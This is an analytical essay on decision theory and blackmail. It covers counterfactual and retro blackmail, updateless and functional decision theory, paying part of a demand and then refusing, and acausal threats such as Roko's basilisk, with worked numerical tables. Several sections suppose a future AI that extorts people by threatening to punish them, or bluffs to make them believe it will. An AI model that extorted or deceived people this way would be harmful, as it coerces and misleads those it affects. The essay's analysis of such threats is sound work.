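*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case called counterfactual blackmail. An AI system has grown rich by trading shares. A researcher who can predict its decisions perfectly from its source code writes a virus that would crash the market and cost the two of them at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the AI system to the researcher can stop it. He hates risk, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure of getting the money.

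If the AI system follows causal decision theory, it will pay. By the time it has to choose, the virus is out, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can see this in the code, so he releases the virus. If he sees instead that the system's policy is to refuse, he leaves the virus alone, because releasing it would cost him $150 million and earn him nothing. Even a risk-neutral researcher would need a chance of payment *p* such that 100*p* > 150(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 0.6.

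In this set-up, the threatener cannot bluff because he cannot call the virus off. The size of the demand is fixed, and the forecast is perfect. Many real threats lack at least one of these features, and the differences matter a great deal for someone who starts refusing after having given in.

Soares and Fallenstein also give a general argument for choosing whole policies. Someone who compares policies can always pick one that responds to each observation exactly as a causal decision theorist would, if that policy happens to be the best. A person who takes each observation as given and then looks for the best act doesn't have the opposite freedom, because once the virus is out she will pay. Judged in advance, then, the first method never does worse and sometimes does better. (Schwarz would reply that someone who is already facing the threat has no reason to judge her options in advance of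 it.)

The blackmailer's forecast need not be perfect for refusing to be the better policy. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that Schwarz criticised, describes a similar case in which the blackmailer demands $1,000 and each side loses $1 million if the victim refuses. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer nine times in 10,000, refusing costs $900 on average, while a payer always gets the letter and loses $1,000. So the theory recommends refusing, even if the victim is already holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If mistakes are more common than one in 1,000, it recommends paying.

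How accurate the predictor must be depends on the stakes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports testing a learning program on a version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor read the program's probability of taking one box, and the experimenters varied how random its forecasts were. Taking one box was the best policy when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, and taking both was best below that. The program chose correctly in each case. For a threat with a demand of 10 and a harm of 50, the corresponding threshold was five in six.

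### Paying part of a demand and then stopping

None of these cases includes someone who starts paying and then stops. The numerical example can be extended to cover her. Suppose the threatener wants his 10 in ten instalments of 1, and let *q* be the share of the demand that the target meets before she reads the counter-argument and stops. The threatener foresees *q* exactly. He also punishes anyone who stops short, at the usual cost to himself of 5 and to her of 50. His threat earns him 10*q*, and he spends 1 on making it and 5 on the punishment, so it pays only if

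10*q* > 1 + 5,

which means *q* > 0.6. Someone who would pay three instalments and then stop is a bad target. The threatener would collect 3 and spend 6, so he does better to leave her alone, although she would certainly have yielded to him at first.

He might instead scale the punishment to the shortfall, so that a woman who has met 30% of the demand suffers 70% of the harm, at 70% of the cost to him. The condition is then

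10*q* > 1 + 5(1 − *q*),

which simplifies to 15*q* > 6, or *q* > 0.4. This is the same inequality that gave the break-even rate for someone who either pays in full or refuses outright. To a threatener who scales his punishments, a person who always pays 30% is worth exactly as much as a person who pays everything three times in ten.

The table shows what each side gets for several values of *q*. The threatener's columns give what he would earn by making the threat. The target's columns show 0 wherever the threatener would lose by making the threat, because he then doesn't make it.

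| Share paid before stopping | Threatener, full punishment | Target, full punishment | Threatener, scaled punishment | Target, scaled punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | +1.5 | −30 |
| 0.8 | +2 | −58 | +6 | −18 |
| 1 (never stops) | +9 | −10 | +9 | −10 |

An early change of mind therefore removes the motive for the threat, despite the first payments. A late change is worse for the woman than none. At *q* = 0.8 with full punishment, the threatener still makes a profit of 2, while she pays 8 and then suffers the harm of 50, losing 58 in total instead of the 10 she would have lost by paying in full. If the threatener foresaw precisely when she would read the counter-argument, updateless and causal decision theorists would agree that she should hand over the last 2.

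The advice can change if he knows less than that. Suppose he always inflicts the full punishment, and can tell only that she is equally likely to come across the counter-argument after two instalments or after eight. She then has four possible policies, one for each combination of what she would do in the two cases.

| If she learns after two | If she learns after eight | Threatener's average result | Her average loss |
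|---|---|---|---|
| Finish paying | Finish paying | +9 | 10 |
| Stop | Finish paying | +2.5 | 31 |
| Finish paying | Stop | +5.5 | 34 |
| Stop | Stop | −1 | 0 (he makes no threat) |

If she starts from the policy in the first row, changing only one response makes her worse off, so she has to change both to gain. Someone who considered the two situations separately could correctly conclude in each that she should keep paying, and so remain a profitable target.

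Dai's first version of updateless decision theory could fail in this way because it chose each act separately. In an example on LessWrong, a program sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing if its choice differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. The first version of the theory might choose $10 in both cases. The revised version compares whole maps and always takes $20. In the threat example, comparing whole maps means she stops paying whenever the counter-argument arrives, even after eight instalments, when another 2 would have bought her safety.

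### When the result no longer holds

The result that an early reversal removes the motive for a threat depends on an accurate predictor, a real punishment and a demand of fixed size. Many people who have given in to a threat cannot count on all three.

Being willing to pay at first hardly reduces the amount of ordinary predictor error that a woman's policy can tolerate. Suppose again that the predictor misjudges both kinds of target with probability *e*. A woman who would stop after three instalments loses 53 when it threatens her by mistake, so her policy beats paying in full as long as 53*e* < 10(1 − *e*), or *e* is below about 0.159. For someone who never pays anything, the limit is one in six, or about 0.167.

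A change of mind may, however, be harder to predict than a simple yes or no. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares distinguishes a whole person from the decision procedure that the person runs. A predictor in the past could have examined how that procedure handles a simple problem, but it had no access to the person with all their later experiences. A late refuser's procedure may settle that she would refuse after reading the counter-argument, but whether she ever reads it depends on things outside her, such as which website she visits. A threatener who understands her reasoning but fails to predict that she will read the counter-argument will expect her to keep paying, and will threaten her.

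Someone who has already received a threat also has evidence that her situation is not the ideal one. If she was going to stop at 30%, and the threatener was accurate and meant to punish her in full, he would have left her alone. Either he misjudged her, he is bluffing, he gains from the threat in some way she doesn't know about, or she is going to pay more than she now intends. The updateless advice is to refuse regardless, because a policy with an exception for threats that have already arrived is a policy of paying. But she can't take comfort from the calculation that no threat would have come, because one did. If the threatener is serious and misjudged her, he will punish her for refusing.

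If the threatener is bluffing, his threat is profitable whenever 10*q* > 1, so he profits from anyone who pays more than one instalment. Reversing after the third does not deter him, but it carries no risk for her, because she loses the 3 she has paid and keeps the other 7. If the threatener instead follows through half the time, at random, his expected cost is 3.5, and he profits once *q* is above 0.35. Early reversal therefore best deters the people who would be most dangerous to refuse.

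*The demand has no fixed size.* If a blackmailer can always ask for more, there is no total for the victim to have paid part of. His profit depends on how much he collects before she stops. If he always inflicts the full punishment when she does, he profits once he has collected more than 6. A victim who has paid 1 a month for two years has given him 24, so the threat has already succeeded, and nothing she does next month could have made it look unprofitable to someone who foresaw those two years. But she can also never finish paying. If she would otherwise pay for another 60 months, she saves 60 by refusing and loses at most 50. An open-ended demand therefore makes a change of mind less useful for deterring threats and more useful for limiting her losses.

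*The whole demand falls due before she can learn anything.* A ransom with a deadline of 24 hours may leave her no time to find the counter-argument. To the threatener, the policy "pay while uninformed, then refuse" is then the same as "pay", and he earns his full 9. This gives him a reason to set short deadlines and to choose people who have never thought about threats. Her change of mind comes too late to affect this threat, but it can still deter someone from threatening her after she has read the argument.

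A threatener might also commit to threatening everyone and punishing every refusal, without adjusting his threats to their targets. He hopes that people will see this and give in. Updateless reasoning can favour such commitments. In an example from LessWrong, Alice says she will beat Bob up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, beating him would take effort and gain her nothing, so under causal decision theory she should let it go. Under updateless decision theory, it may be right for her to carry out the threat, because people seldom steal from someone who is known to do so.

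Critics of the updateless case for refusal point out that both sides can reason like this. The target wants a policy that doesn't depend on how the threatener came to make the threat, so that threateners will adapt to her. The threatener likewise wants a policy that doesn't depend on how she will respond, so that she will adapt to him. If both hold to these policies, he punishes her and they both lose. The definition of a policy doesn't determine who should give way. But the threatener loses 6 on every target who refuses, so on the standard numbers he comes out ahead only if more than four in ten give in. One woman's refusal will not change that share by much, and a policy that would have protected her from a threatener who studied her may not help against this one.

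### Giving in some of the time

A target can make threats unprofitable without refusing every one. Some defenders of this kind of decision theory propose giving in at random, with a probability just low enough that the threatener would do better, on average, to make no threat.

The idea comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair. Rejecting every lower offer would leave her with nothing whenever the two disagree about what is fair, but accepting every lower offer would encourage more of them. So when the proposer offers her $4 and wants to keep $6, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. He then expects slightly less than $5, which is worse for him than proposing an even split, and she still gets her $4 most of the time. By the same rule,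 she accepts an offer of $1 with a probability just under 5/9.

In the numerical example, a serious threatener breaks even if the target gives in 40% of the time, so the target could give in slightly less often than that. The threatener would then lose a little on average from each threat. The target benefits when somebody threatens her by mistake, because she loses about 34 on average (10 in four cases out of ten, and 50 in the other six) instead of the 50 she would lose if she always refused. This policy is more robust than strict refusal because it beats always giving in until the predictor's error rate reaches about 23%, while strict refusal does so only until about 17%.

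The improvement is far greater when carrying out the threat would badly hurt the threatener. In the blackmail case from *Functional Decision Theory*, he gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1 million if he carries out the threat. She could pay him 999 times out of 1,000, and he would still lose about a dollar on average by threatening her. If a threat came anyway, she would lose about $2,000 on average, instead of the full million she would lose under strict refusal. A policy of refusal looks much less fanatical once it allows her to pay this often.

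But she has to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. A target who gives in 39% of the time will still attract bluffers. If she can't tell them from serious threateners and wants to discourage both, she has to give in less than 10% of the time, the rate at which bluffers break even. Her average loss to a serious threatener is then about 46, which is hardly better than if she refused every time. Under the proposal, someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs should refuse outright.

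The randomness must also be unpredictable to the threatener. If he can foresee how the dice will fall, he will threaten her only when she is going to pay, and he will earn 9 each time. A person who relies on her own moods for randomness risks being predicted by anyone who knows her well. She must also be willing to suffer the harm when the dice require her to refuse, so the mixed policy does not solve the problem of keeping to a plan under pressure.

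### What one payment shows about a policy

Someone who has paid once may still have a sound policy. If she gives in at random 30% of the time, she will have made a few payments, but a serious threatener would still lose by threatening her. The same is true of someone who pays until she learns better, provided she learns early enough. Having paid once does show that she didn't have the best policy, which is to refuse no matter what she knows at the time. On the standard numbers, this flaw costs her only the few instalments she paid, and nothing if nobody threatens her.

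The frightened donor can apply this to herself. She worries that giving money has put her among the people worth threatening. Suppose the demand was for all her spare income over 40 working years, and she gave two years' worth before she read the counter-argument. Even if we grant that the threatener exists and could predict her, a predictor good enough to foresee that she would start giving should also have foreseen that she would stop after meeting 5% of the demand. Its forecast would have included the afternoon on which she read that she ought to ignore it. (If the forecast came from a copy of her made before she changed, a causal decision theorist would raise the problem of retro-blackmail.)

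This way of thinking is easy to abuse. Anyone who pays can tell themselves that their policy was always to pay this time and refuse the next. If they apply that rule each time, they will always pay, and a predictor will treat them as someone who does. "Pay until I have understood the counter-argument" is different because a person can come to understand the argument only once, so the policy covers only the payments they made before then.

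*Functional Decision Theory* describes a woman who follows the theory and has received a blackmail letter. She could switch to causal decision theory just long enough to pay, then switch back. Reasoning by the theory, she doesn't want to, because a procedure that allowed the switch would be one that pays, and blackmailers would seek out the people who used it.

A person can adopt the same rule without settling the theory behind it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recommends that people commit now, in general terms, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. It suggests as a model the ordinary experience of deciding at night to get up early and then doing it, though that is much easier than refusing a serious threat. A woman who has paid three instalments can make this commitment before the fourth is due. If she then pays the fourth anyway,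 she can no longer explain it by saying she didn't know better, and a predictor should have seen that her policy was to pay even after understanding why she shouldn't.

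## The view that yielding once makes refusal come too late

Some people who have given in to a threat accept the whole case for refusing but conclude that it is too late for them to benefit. They think refusing protects only people who decided to refuse before the threatener formed a judgement of them. If that is right, someone who starts refusing now risks punishment without gaining any protection.

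The LessWrong user Horosphere defended this view in an April 2026 post arguing that the basilisk may work on humans. The post was for readers who have thought about the argument so much that they no longer trust themselves to ignore it safely. Such readers may have crossed a "logical event horizon", beyond which trying to return to ignorance only makes things worse. They may have learned that they should have precommitted against such threats only when it was too late to be certain that doing so would still work. Horosphere thought it extremely unlikely that they could free themselves by "postcommitting" (committing after the fact) not to think about the matter.

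Horosphere at first dismissed the basilisk on causal grounds, though uneasily. It began to make sense to them only when they learned about functional decision theory. They also wrote that, because of the basilisk, they would not contribute to AI alignment even if they could. The view can therefore do harm, since someone who thinks it is too late to refuse has a reason to keep yielding.

Resolving not to think about a threat is different from resolving not to act on it. A refuser can think about the threat every day, as long as she does what she would have done without it. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon advises frightened readers to find something else to think about, but as a remedy for anxiety, which he thinks further analysis makes worse. He knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and don't worry about extortion, so understanding these ideas doesn't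 trap everyone. But he admitted he had never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried.

The argument for "too late" has three premises:

1. The threatener chooses targets by what they were like, or what they had thought, at some earlier time.
2. That time has passed.
3. Nothing a person does now can change what they were like then.

The premises seem to imply that people who have already given in can't now affect whether the threatener chose them, so refusing can only bring on the harm. The second and third premises are hard to deny, but the argument works only if the threatener's judgement left out the person's later refusal. The judgement may have taken it into account, because what a person was like in March may include how she was going to behave in April. Similarly, a doctor who examines her in March can learn a good deal about how she will be in April.

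### Blackmail based on an old copy

The best technical support for the view comes from a case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail. It uses the virus from their earlier case, which costs the researcher and the AI system $150 million each unless the AI system pays him $100 million. This time the researcher has a copy of the AI system's original source code. After he gets the copy, but before he decides about the virus, the AI system can rewrite itself so that it will never pay. The researcher knows this, and has to work out from the old code whether the AI system will do so.

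If the AI system follows causal decision theory, it treats the researcher's forecast as a fact about the old copy that nothing it does now can affect. The table shows its results in millions of dollars.

| Forecast from the old code | It rewrites itself | It stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| It will rewrite itself | 0 | 0 |
| It will not rewrite itself | −150 | −100 |

If the researcher predicts that the AI system will rewrite itself, he doesn't release the virus, and rewriting gains the system nothing. If he predicts that it won't, he releases the virus, and a system that can no longer pay loses an extra $50 million. Rewriting never helps and sometimes hurts, so the system stays as it is. The researcher can follow the same reasoning in the old code, so he releases the virus and collects his money.

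Soares and Fallenstein add that the AI system might even pay to avoid the change. If it were certain that the old copy would have stayed as it was, it would give up $49 million to stop someone from making it unable to pay. If it thought there was only a one-half chance of that, it would give up a little under $25 million. A woman would be reasoning the same way if she turned down a free, reliable way to make herself refuse, on the grounds that her blackmailer had already judged her by last year's letters.

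An AI system that had followed updateless decision theory from the start would refuse. It regards the researcher's copy as another run of the procedure it is now using, so whatever it concludes about rewriting itself, the copy will conclude too. It can therefore rule out the two outcomes in the table where the forecast is wrong. In the remaining two, it loses nothing if it rewrites itself and $100 million if it doesn't. It chooses to rewrite itself, and the researcher foresees this and never releases the virus.

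Soares and Fallenstein point out that an AI system could choose between whole plans and still pay if it treated the old copy as independent of its choice. It also has to ask what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer wherever anyone ran it. In 2014 they conceded that nobody had a satisfactory formal account of how to answer such questions, so the updateless solution rests partly on an idea its supporters had not fully worked out.

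Retro blackmail gives less support than it first seems to the view that yielding once makes refusal come too late. The AI system in the example has never paid anyone, and its difficulty comes entirely from the age of the researcher's copy. Because he works from the original code, the system would have had no better reason to rewrite itself before he obtained the copy. For a causal AI system, it was too late as soon as it was switched on. Similarly, if a threatener examined two people in February and relies only on what he found then, a payment one of them made in March does not affect his choice.

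### What a causal agent can still protect

A simpler game shows where the limit is. Someone is about to copy an AI system, which will then play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Before the copying, causal decision theory recommends that the AI system rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, the theory recommends not rewriting itself. The AI system has the same goals at both times, but the recommendation changes because a rewrite no longer affects the other player. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* on average, while defecting is worth 2*p* + 1.

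Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causal AI system that can rewrite itself will choose to act, from then on, in whatever way it would have been best to commit to at the moment of the rewrite. It will do well against predictions people make after that moment and badly against earlier ones. LessWrong writers call the result "Son of CDT", where CDT stands for causal decision theory. *Son of CDT*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes how it would play Newcomb's problem. The rewritten program takes one box if the predictor examines that program, but takes both if the predictor examined the original program and worked out what it would turn into. Any further programs it writes keep the same cut-off date, so it can't improve its position by rewriting itself again.

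By causal reasoning, the original program has a reason to make an exception for old predictions. Suppose it rewrites itself at seven o'clock, and the being may have examined it at six. If it did, the boxes are already filled or empty, so a successor that takes both will leave with $1,000 more than one that takes a single box. One could object that the being would have foreseen a successor without the exception and put in the million. But a program that gave any weight to this would have been taking one box all along.

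Causal decision theory thus gives limited protection to someone who has already yielded. If she adopts a policy of refusal on 1 June, the theory recommends refusing anyone who forms a judgement of her after that date and considering older threats on their merits, which means paying 10 to avoid losing 50 if the threatener is serious.

She will seldom know when a threatener made up his mind, and one who knew about her exception would have a reason to claim he decided in May. Suppose she needs one rule for everybody, and that threateners judge her accurately when they look and always follow through. If she pays them all, each costs her 10. If she refuses them all, those who looked after 1 June leave her alone, and those who looked before it cost her 50 each. Refusing is cheaper as long as fewer than one in five looked before. For most people this share will fall over the years, because new threateners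 can see only what they are like now and whatever records they have left behind. An AI system is worse off, because anyone who keeps its original code can judge it by that code indefinitely.

### What a forecast of the earlier person includes

A threatener who examined someone before she changed may still have predicted the change. In retro blackmail, the researcher has only the AI system's old code, but he uses it to forecast what the system will do after it has had a chance to rewrite itself. If the system is going to refuse, it is no worse off because his copy is old. Similarly, an early forecast does not harm a frightened woman if it includes a change of mind that would make threatening her unprofitable.

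Everyone who refuses threats on principle started doing so at some point, and most of them had given in to a bully as children. If refusal protected only people who had already adopted it when someone could first have examined them, it would protect nobody. It also protects a person who adopts it later, because someone who examined her earlier could tell that she would come to refuse.

Sometimes he can't tell, because she may or may not come across the counter-argument. Suppose the threatener knows that she will pay 10 if she hasn't read the counter-argument by the time the money is due, and nothing if she has. Let *r* be the chance, as things stand when he examines her, that she will read it in time. The threat pays him if

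10(1 − *r*) > 1 + 5*r*,

which means *r* < 0.6. If she is very likely to read it, he leaves her alone, even if by bad luck she never does. If *r* is only 0.2, he threatens her, and one time in five he finds that she has read it.

For a woman in that position, it really is too late to prevent the threat. An updateless decision theorist may even agree that she should pay. Judged from the time of the examination, a plan to refuse if she has read the counter-argument loses 50 one time in five and 10 the rest of the time, an average of 18, while a plan to pay in either case loses 10. This assumes that he is serious and that no other threatener's behaviour depends on her plan. If refusing would also spare her more than four later payments of 10, the plan to refuse is better.

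A threatener who could look again before acting would normally do so, because he loses 6 on every target who refuses. The researcher relies on old code because that is all he has. A future AI, by contrast, would be looking back over somebody's life after both the payments and the refusal, and would have no obvious reason to judge the person only by the month when they were most afraid.

A defender of the view could answer that the threatener has committed in advance to disregarding any later change of mind, because otherwise his targets could escape simply by changing. This answer is coherent, and it would separate late refusers from people who were never frightened. But like any threatener who commits to punishing every refusal, he profits only if more than four in ten of the people he once frightened go on paying. He won't pass that mark if most of them stop. He probably will if most of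 them believe that it is too late to stop, so the belief helps to create the conditions that would make it true.

### Whether the frightened and the informed person decide in the same way

The updateless AI system in retro blackmail can be confident about the old copy because both reason in the same way. A person who has just changed how she makes decisions can't assume that her earlier self reasoned as she does now. When the threatener examined her, she was frightened and thinking only about consequences. Neither of them may have gone through the reasoning that now leads her to refuse before he made his forecast. Soares accepts that a decision procedure can in a sense control the past, but holds that it can control only what comes after the first time something runs it. If neither of them had gone through the new reasoning by then, it cannot have influenced his forecast.

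His distinction between a whole person and the decision procedure they run helps to show when later reasoning could have shaped an earlier forecast. He imagines a predictor called Omicron, who can't tell what picture a person will draw but can easily tell whether they will take one box. A settled reasoner decides about the box with a short calculation, which Omicron can also do. He also compares two people with calculators. One checks whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the result. The other later tests whether 1331 is prime, doing the same division along the way. The shared step settles part of both results, but it would be strange to say that the second, longer calculation caused the bet. Likewise, a late refuser's months of fear and reading did not shape an earlier forecast, though one simple step in her reasoning might match a step that the threatener had already worked through.

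Soares adds that when people are still undecided about these problems, their answers depend on much more about them, including their temperament and the arguments they happen to have heard lately. Most frightened readers are probably like this, which makes them hard to predict, since a threatener would have to model nearly the whole person to know what they will do. For the same reason, someone who refuses late has little reason to be confident that the threatener predicted her present conclusion.

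Even while she was paying, though, she was already someone whom an argument about which plans do best could persuade to refuse. A perfect causal decision theorist would never have come to refuse threats based on old forecasts, because causal reasoning always counts against it, so she was not one even then. A threatener who examined her closely enough to predict her at all could have discovered that she could be persuaded. He might still have failed to foresee that she would read the argument, in which case the calculation with *r* applies.

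Horosphere's history shows that people can change in this way. Functional decision theory changed how they thought about predictions that somebody might already have made, which causal decision theory would not have recommended. This made the threat more convincing to them, but the theory also contains the argument for refusing.

### Committing to whatever one should have committed to

The date someone adopts a policy of refusing threats matters only if a threatener judged them before then. Schmied argues in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* that this problem hardly arises for humans.

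His main aim is to make updateless reasoning acceptable to people who find it absurd. He uses the term "the great commitment" for the general rule of doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier, even in situations a person has never thought about. He argues that anyone who makes this commitment will act as functional decision theory recommends. They only have to be loyal to the self who made it. They don't have to believe that their choices control past predictions, or that it is rational to refuse once the threat has arrived.

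Schmied illustrates it with Parfit's story of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at predicting what people will do will take him to the city only if the driver expects him to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once they arrive, the hitchhiker could walk away and keep his money. If he has made the great commitment, he pays, because he would have wanted to be bound to pay. Schmied's hitchhiker is thankful that he made the commitment before he went into the desert.

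Suppose the hitchhiker first hears of the commitment at the cash machine. As worded, it still requires him to pay, but he is already in the city and has no selfish reason to adopt a commitment that covers this ride as well as later ones. A late refuser is in the same position. She clearly gains by committing herself against threateners who have not yet judged her. Causal and updateless theories disagree about whether she should also include those who already have, and calling the policy a commitment doesn't settle that disagreement.

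Schmied answers that the disputed class is empty, because nobody has been predicting people closely enough before they make the commitment for the difference to matter. A predictor would have to distinguish someone who was going to make the great commitment from someone who was going to adopt functional decision theory, and Schmied finds this hard to imagine because the two are so alike.

The date on which someone adopts a policy of refusing threats can matter even when nobody is predicting them closely, because a crude forecast is more likely than a detailed one to miss a change of mind. A gang with last year's list of companies that paid may know nothing about how their directors reason. It won't know that one company has since decided never to pay again, so it will send that company a demand despite the new policy. No blackmailer can predict anyone perfectly, which is a good reply to the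 fear of a perfect predictor, but it doesn't solve the problem of outdated forecasts.

However, a crude threatener can usually correct his mistake. The company can tell the gang that it won't pay, and the gang can decide not to spend anything on carrying out the threat. The researcher can't back down once he has released the virus, because only a payment will stop it. A refusal that comes too late to prevent an ordinary threat may still affect whether the threatener carries it out.

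Making the general commitment without exceptions could also badly harm the person who makes it. Schmied tests it on a problem adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill, in which the last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. If he takes the right-hand box, he will have to spend a few hours cleaning. The left-hand box contains a bomb, which he can see. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there only because it expected him to take the right-hand box. Before the prediction, the best plan was to take the left-hand box, because the predictor would then almost certainly have left it empty. Someone who has made the commitment must still follow this plan, and he burns to death. Schmied accepts this and leaves open whether a real person could go through with it.

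A late refuser who makes no exceptions accepts a milder version of the same risk. She will suffer the harm of 50 from every serious threatener who judged her by her old habits and won't reconsider. If she gives in to those threateners, she avoids this harm and keeps her protection against anyone who judges her correctly from now on. But she then has to tell the two groups apart, and she gives newcomers a reason to lie about when they made up their minds.

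### Failing against some threateners

Late refusal therefore fails in some cases. It cannot prevent a threat from someone who judged the target before she changed, did not foresee the change, and had no later chance to revise his judgment. If he also means to carry out the threat, refusing may leave her worse off than giving in. The image of an event horizon suggests something close to a much stronger claim, that late refusal is impossible or always makes things worse.

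The claim that refusal comes too late after yielding once is true only if refusing is worse than continuing to yield, whoever the threatener is. A woman whose blackmailer chose her from an old list could not have prevented his threat, but she still does better to refuse if he is very unlikely to follow through, or if his demands would continue until meeting them was worse for her than the harm he threatens. Even if one threatener judged her too early for her refusal to influence him, that is no reason to pay the next one, who may be judging her today.

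Horosphere's more careful wording was that a reader may learn about precommitment too late to be certain it will work. But people who refuse from the start can't be certain either, because threateners sometimes mistake them for people who will give in.

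## The view that a threat known only through an argument never takes hold

Sceptics about acausal threats say that a frightened donor who gave money because she read a description of a threat has nothing to take back. Her payment gave no future agent a reason to punish her, and neither will stopping. On this view she doesn't have to convince anybody that she has changed. The argument that it is too late to refuse after giving in doesn't apply to her, because it assumes that a threatener singled her out before she changed.

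This is no help to a company with a ransom note from a real gang, because the view covers only acausal threats.

### Why a future agent would gain nothing by punishing

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of the case in a 2014 Reddit comment, which LessWrong's wiki reproduces. He starts with what he calls the most blatant obstacle: punishing people for what they did earlier would use up an AI's resources and gain it nothing. Once the AI exists, carrying out the threat can't frighten anyone into creating it, whereas a gang that carries out a threat may frighten its next victim.

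He doesn't rest his case on this, because it assumes causal decision theory. He concedes that most rival theories, which allow two agents to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, also weaken the first obstacle. An agent that can keep a bargain after it has stopped being useful might also carry out a threat that is no longer useful.

Yudkowsky's next reason would hold even under a different theory. The best outcome for a blackmailing AI is that people believe it will punish them and it then doesn't bother to. This is like persuading the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate and then betraying them. To rule that out, a person would need very strong knowledge of the AI. Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to get themselves blackmailed, even if they were trying to. He also couldn't see why anyone would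 try.

In the earlier numerical example, a bluffer's break-even rate was 0.1, against 0.4 for a threatener who follows through. An acausal threatener sends no message, which saves the cost of 1 and lowers these rates to 0 and 1/3. A bluffer therefore profits from anyone who ever pays.

So a great many imaginable agents would like people to believe in their threats. For one of them to have a reason to punish, people must respond differently to punishers and bluffers. Let *p* be the chance that the target yields to an agent that really would punish her, and *b* the chance that she yields to one that is bluffing. A policy of punishing beats a policy of bluffing only if

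10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 10*b*,

which simplifies to *p* − *b* > (1 − *p*)/2. If she would yield to a real punisher 40% of the time, for example, she must yield to bluffers less than 10% of the time.

Someone who gives money because an article scared her can't tell punishers from bluffers, so her chance of paying a punisher (*p*) equals her chance of paying a bluffer (*b*), and the condition fails. It fails however often she pays, even if she has stopped altogether. Stopping lowers both chances equally, so the agent has no more reason to punish her than before.

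The same reasoning answers the objection that the threat must at least work on people who believe it. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* compares the threat to a voodoo doll, which affects only true believers, but that won't comfort someone who does believe. Her belief explains only why she gives in. An agent has a motive to punish her only if she could have found out that it was bluffing.

Yudkowsky added that he knew of other obstacles but was withholding them in case somebody found a way around the ones he had described. Readers can't evaluate the undisclosed obstacles, so they can judge his case only by those he described.

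### How much a person would need to know

In a LessWrong exchange about whether there is any single good reason not to worry, one reader objected that a rough model of the AI might be enough. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's moves, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it would rather lose a pawn than its queen. People might similarly predict that a future AI will prefer existing to not existing. The reader also cited Yudkowsky's suggestion that it could be rational to cooperate with an AI in another universe that cares only about making paperclips, although no human could model such an AI closely.

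Other participants replied that people know all the rules of chess and have watched many games, but have nothing similar for the minds of future AIs. That is true, but a more direct answer is that the rough model doesn't predict whether an AI will bluff or punish, which is the one difference that matters. It predicts that an AI will want to exist, and both kinds want that equally. The paperclip case doesn't help much either, because both sides there gain from the arrangement and have a reason to make it work, while the target of a threat has no reason to make herself easier to threaten.

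A commenter on Raemon's post suggested that punishing someone might slightly increase the chance that people cooperate, and that this might be enough to make it worthwhile. If the agent in the example lost 0.001 instead of 5 by punishing, as an AI with enormous resources might, then with *p* at 0.4, *p* would have to exceed *b* by only 0.00006. The sceptics' argument would then hold only if the target had almost no ability to spot a bluff, whereas before it was enough for that ability to be poor.

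The gain of 10 is also too high, because one person's donation barely affects whether a particular AI comes to exist. The novelist Charles Stross, whom *Roko's basilisk* cites, points out that if people build a simple AI that then improves itself many times over, they are only very indirectly responsible for the final result. Blaming them for its late arrival would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee him. If the gain shrinks along with the cost, the target again needs a real ability to tell punishers from bluffers.

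One participant recalled someone asking Soares whether an AI could reduce the chance of following through to below about one in 10²⁴. Soares, giving an informed opinion rather than a calculation, reportedly answered "Flatly: yes", because the AI would know that the person couldn't check.

*Roko's basilisk* also lists conditions that must all hold. Among other things, the AI must be able to reconstruct a close copy of someone who may have died long before, and must have no better use for the resources than tormenting it. The person must also care about the copy's pain as if it were her own, or the prospect would not move her. If ten independent conditions each had a one in ten chance of holding, the chance that all ten held would be one in ten billion. A participant in the exchange estimated about that figure for his own case, give or take a factor of a hundred. The worried reader thought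 that obeying changed the odds by more than one in a thousand, and Roko once mentioned numbers like one in 500.

A low probability isn't enough reason to ignore a threat if the imagined harm has no limit. If the probability is one in ten billion, paying 10 to avoid any harm above 100 billion still looks worthwhile. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks his victim into paying by promising a fantastically large reward. The argument about bluffing is more useful here than a very low probability because, if it is right, the agent has no motive to inflict the harm, however large.

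### Rival threateners

Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that it was just as reasonable to imagine an AI opposed to Roko's. If one AI punishes people who didn't help create it, another might punish people who did. RationalWiki's article connects this with the standard reply to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should devote themselves to God because the possible reward and punishment are infinite. The reply is that some of the many possible gods might punish people who worship out of calculation. Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines how much the basilisk owes to older religious arguments. Roko made the comparison with Pascal's wager in 2020 and agreed that the same reply defeats both.

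The reply can work even if the two AIs aren't equally likely. Suppose that each would inflict a harm of 50, that obeying A means a loss of 10, and that A is more likely than B by *d*. Obeying is worthwhile only if 50*d* is more than 10, so *d* must be above 0.2. If the harm is 5 billion, *d* only has to be above two in a billion. If the harm is unlimited, any *d* above zero is enough, so the sceptic has to show that nobody knows which AI is more likely.

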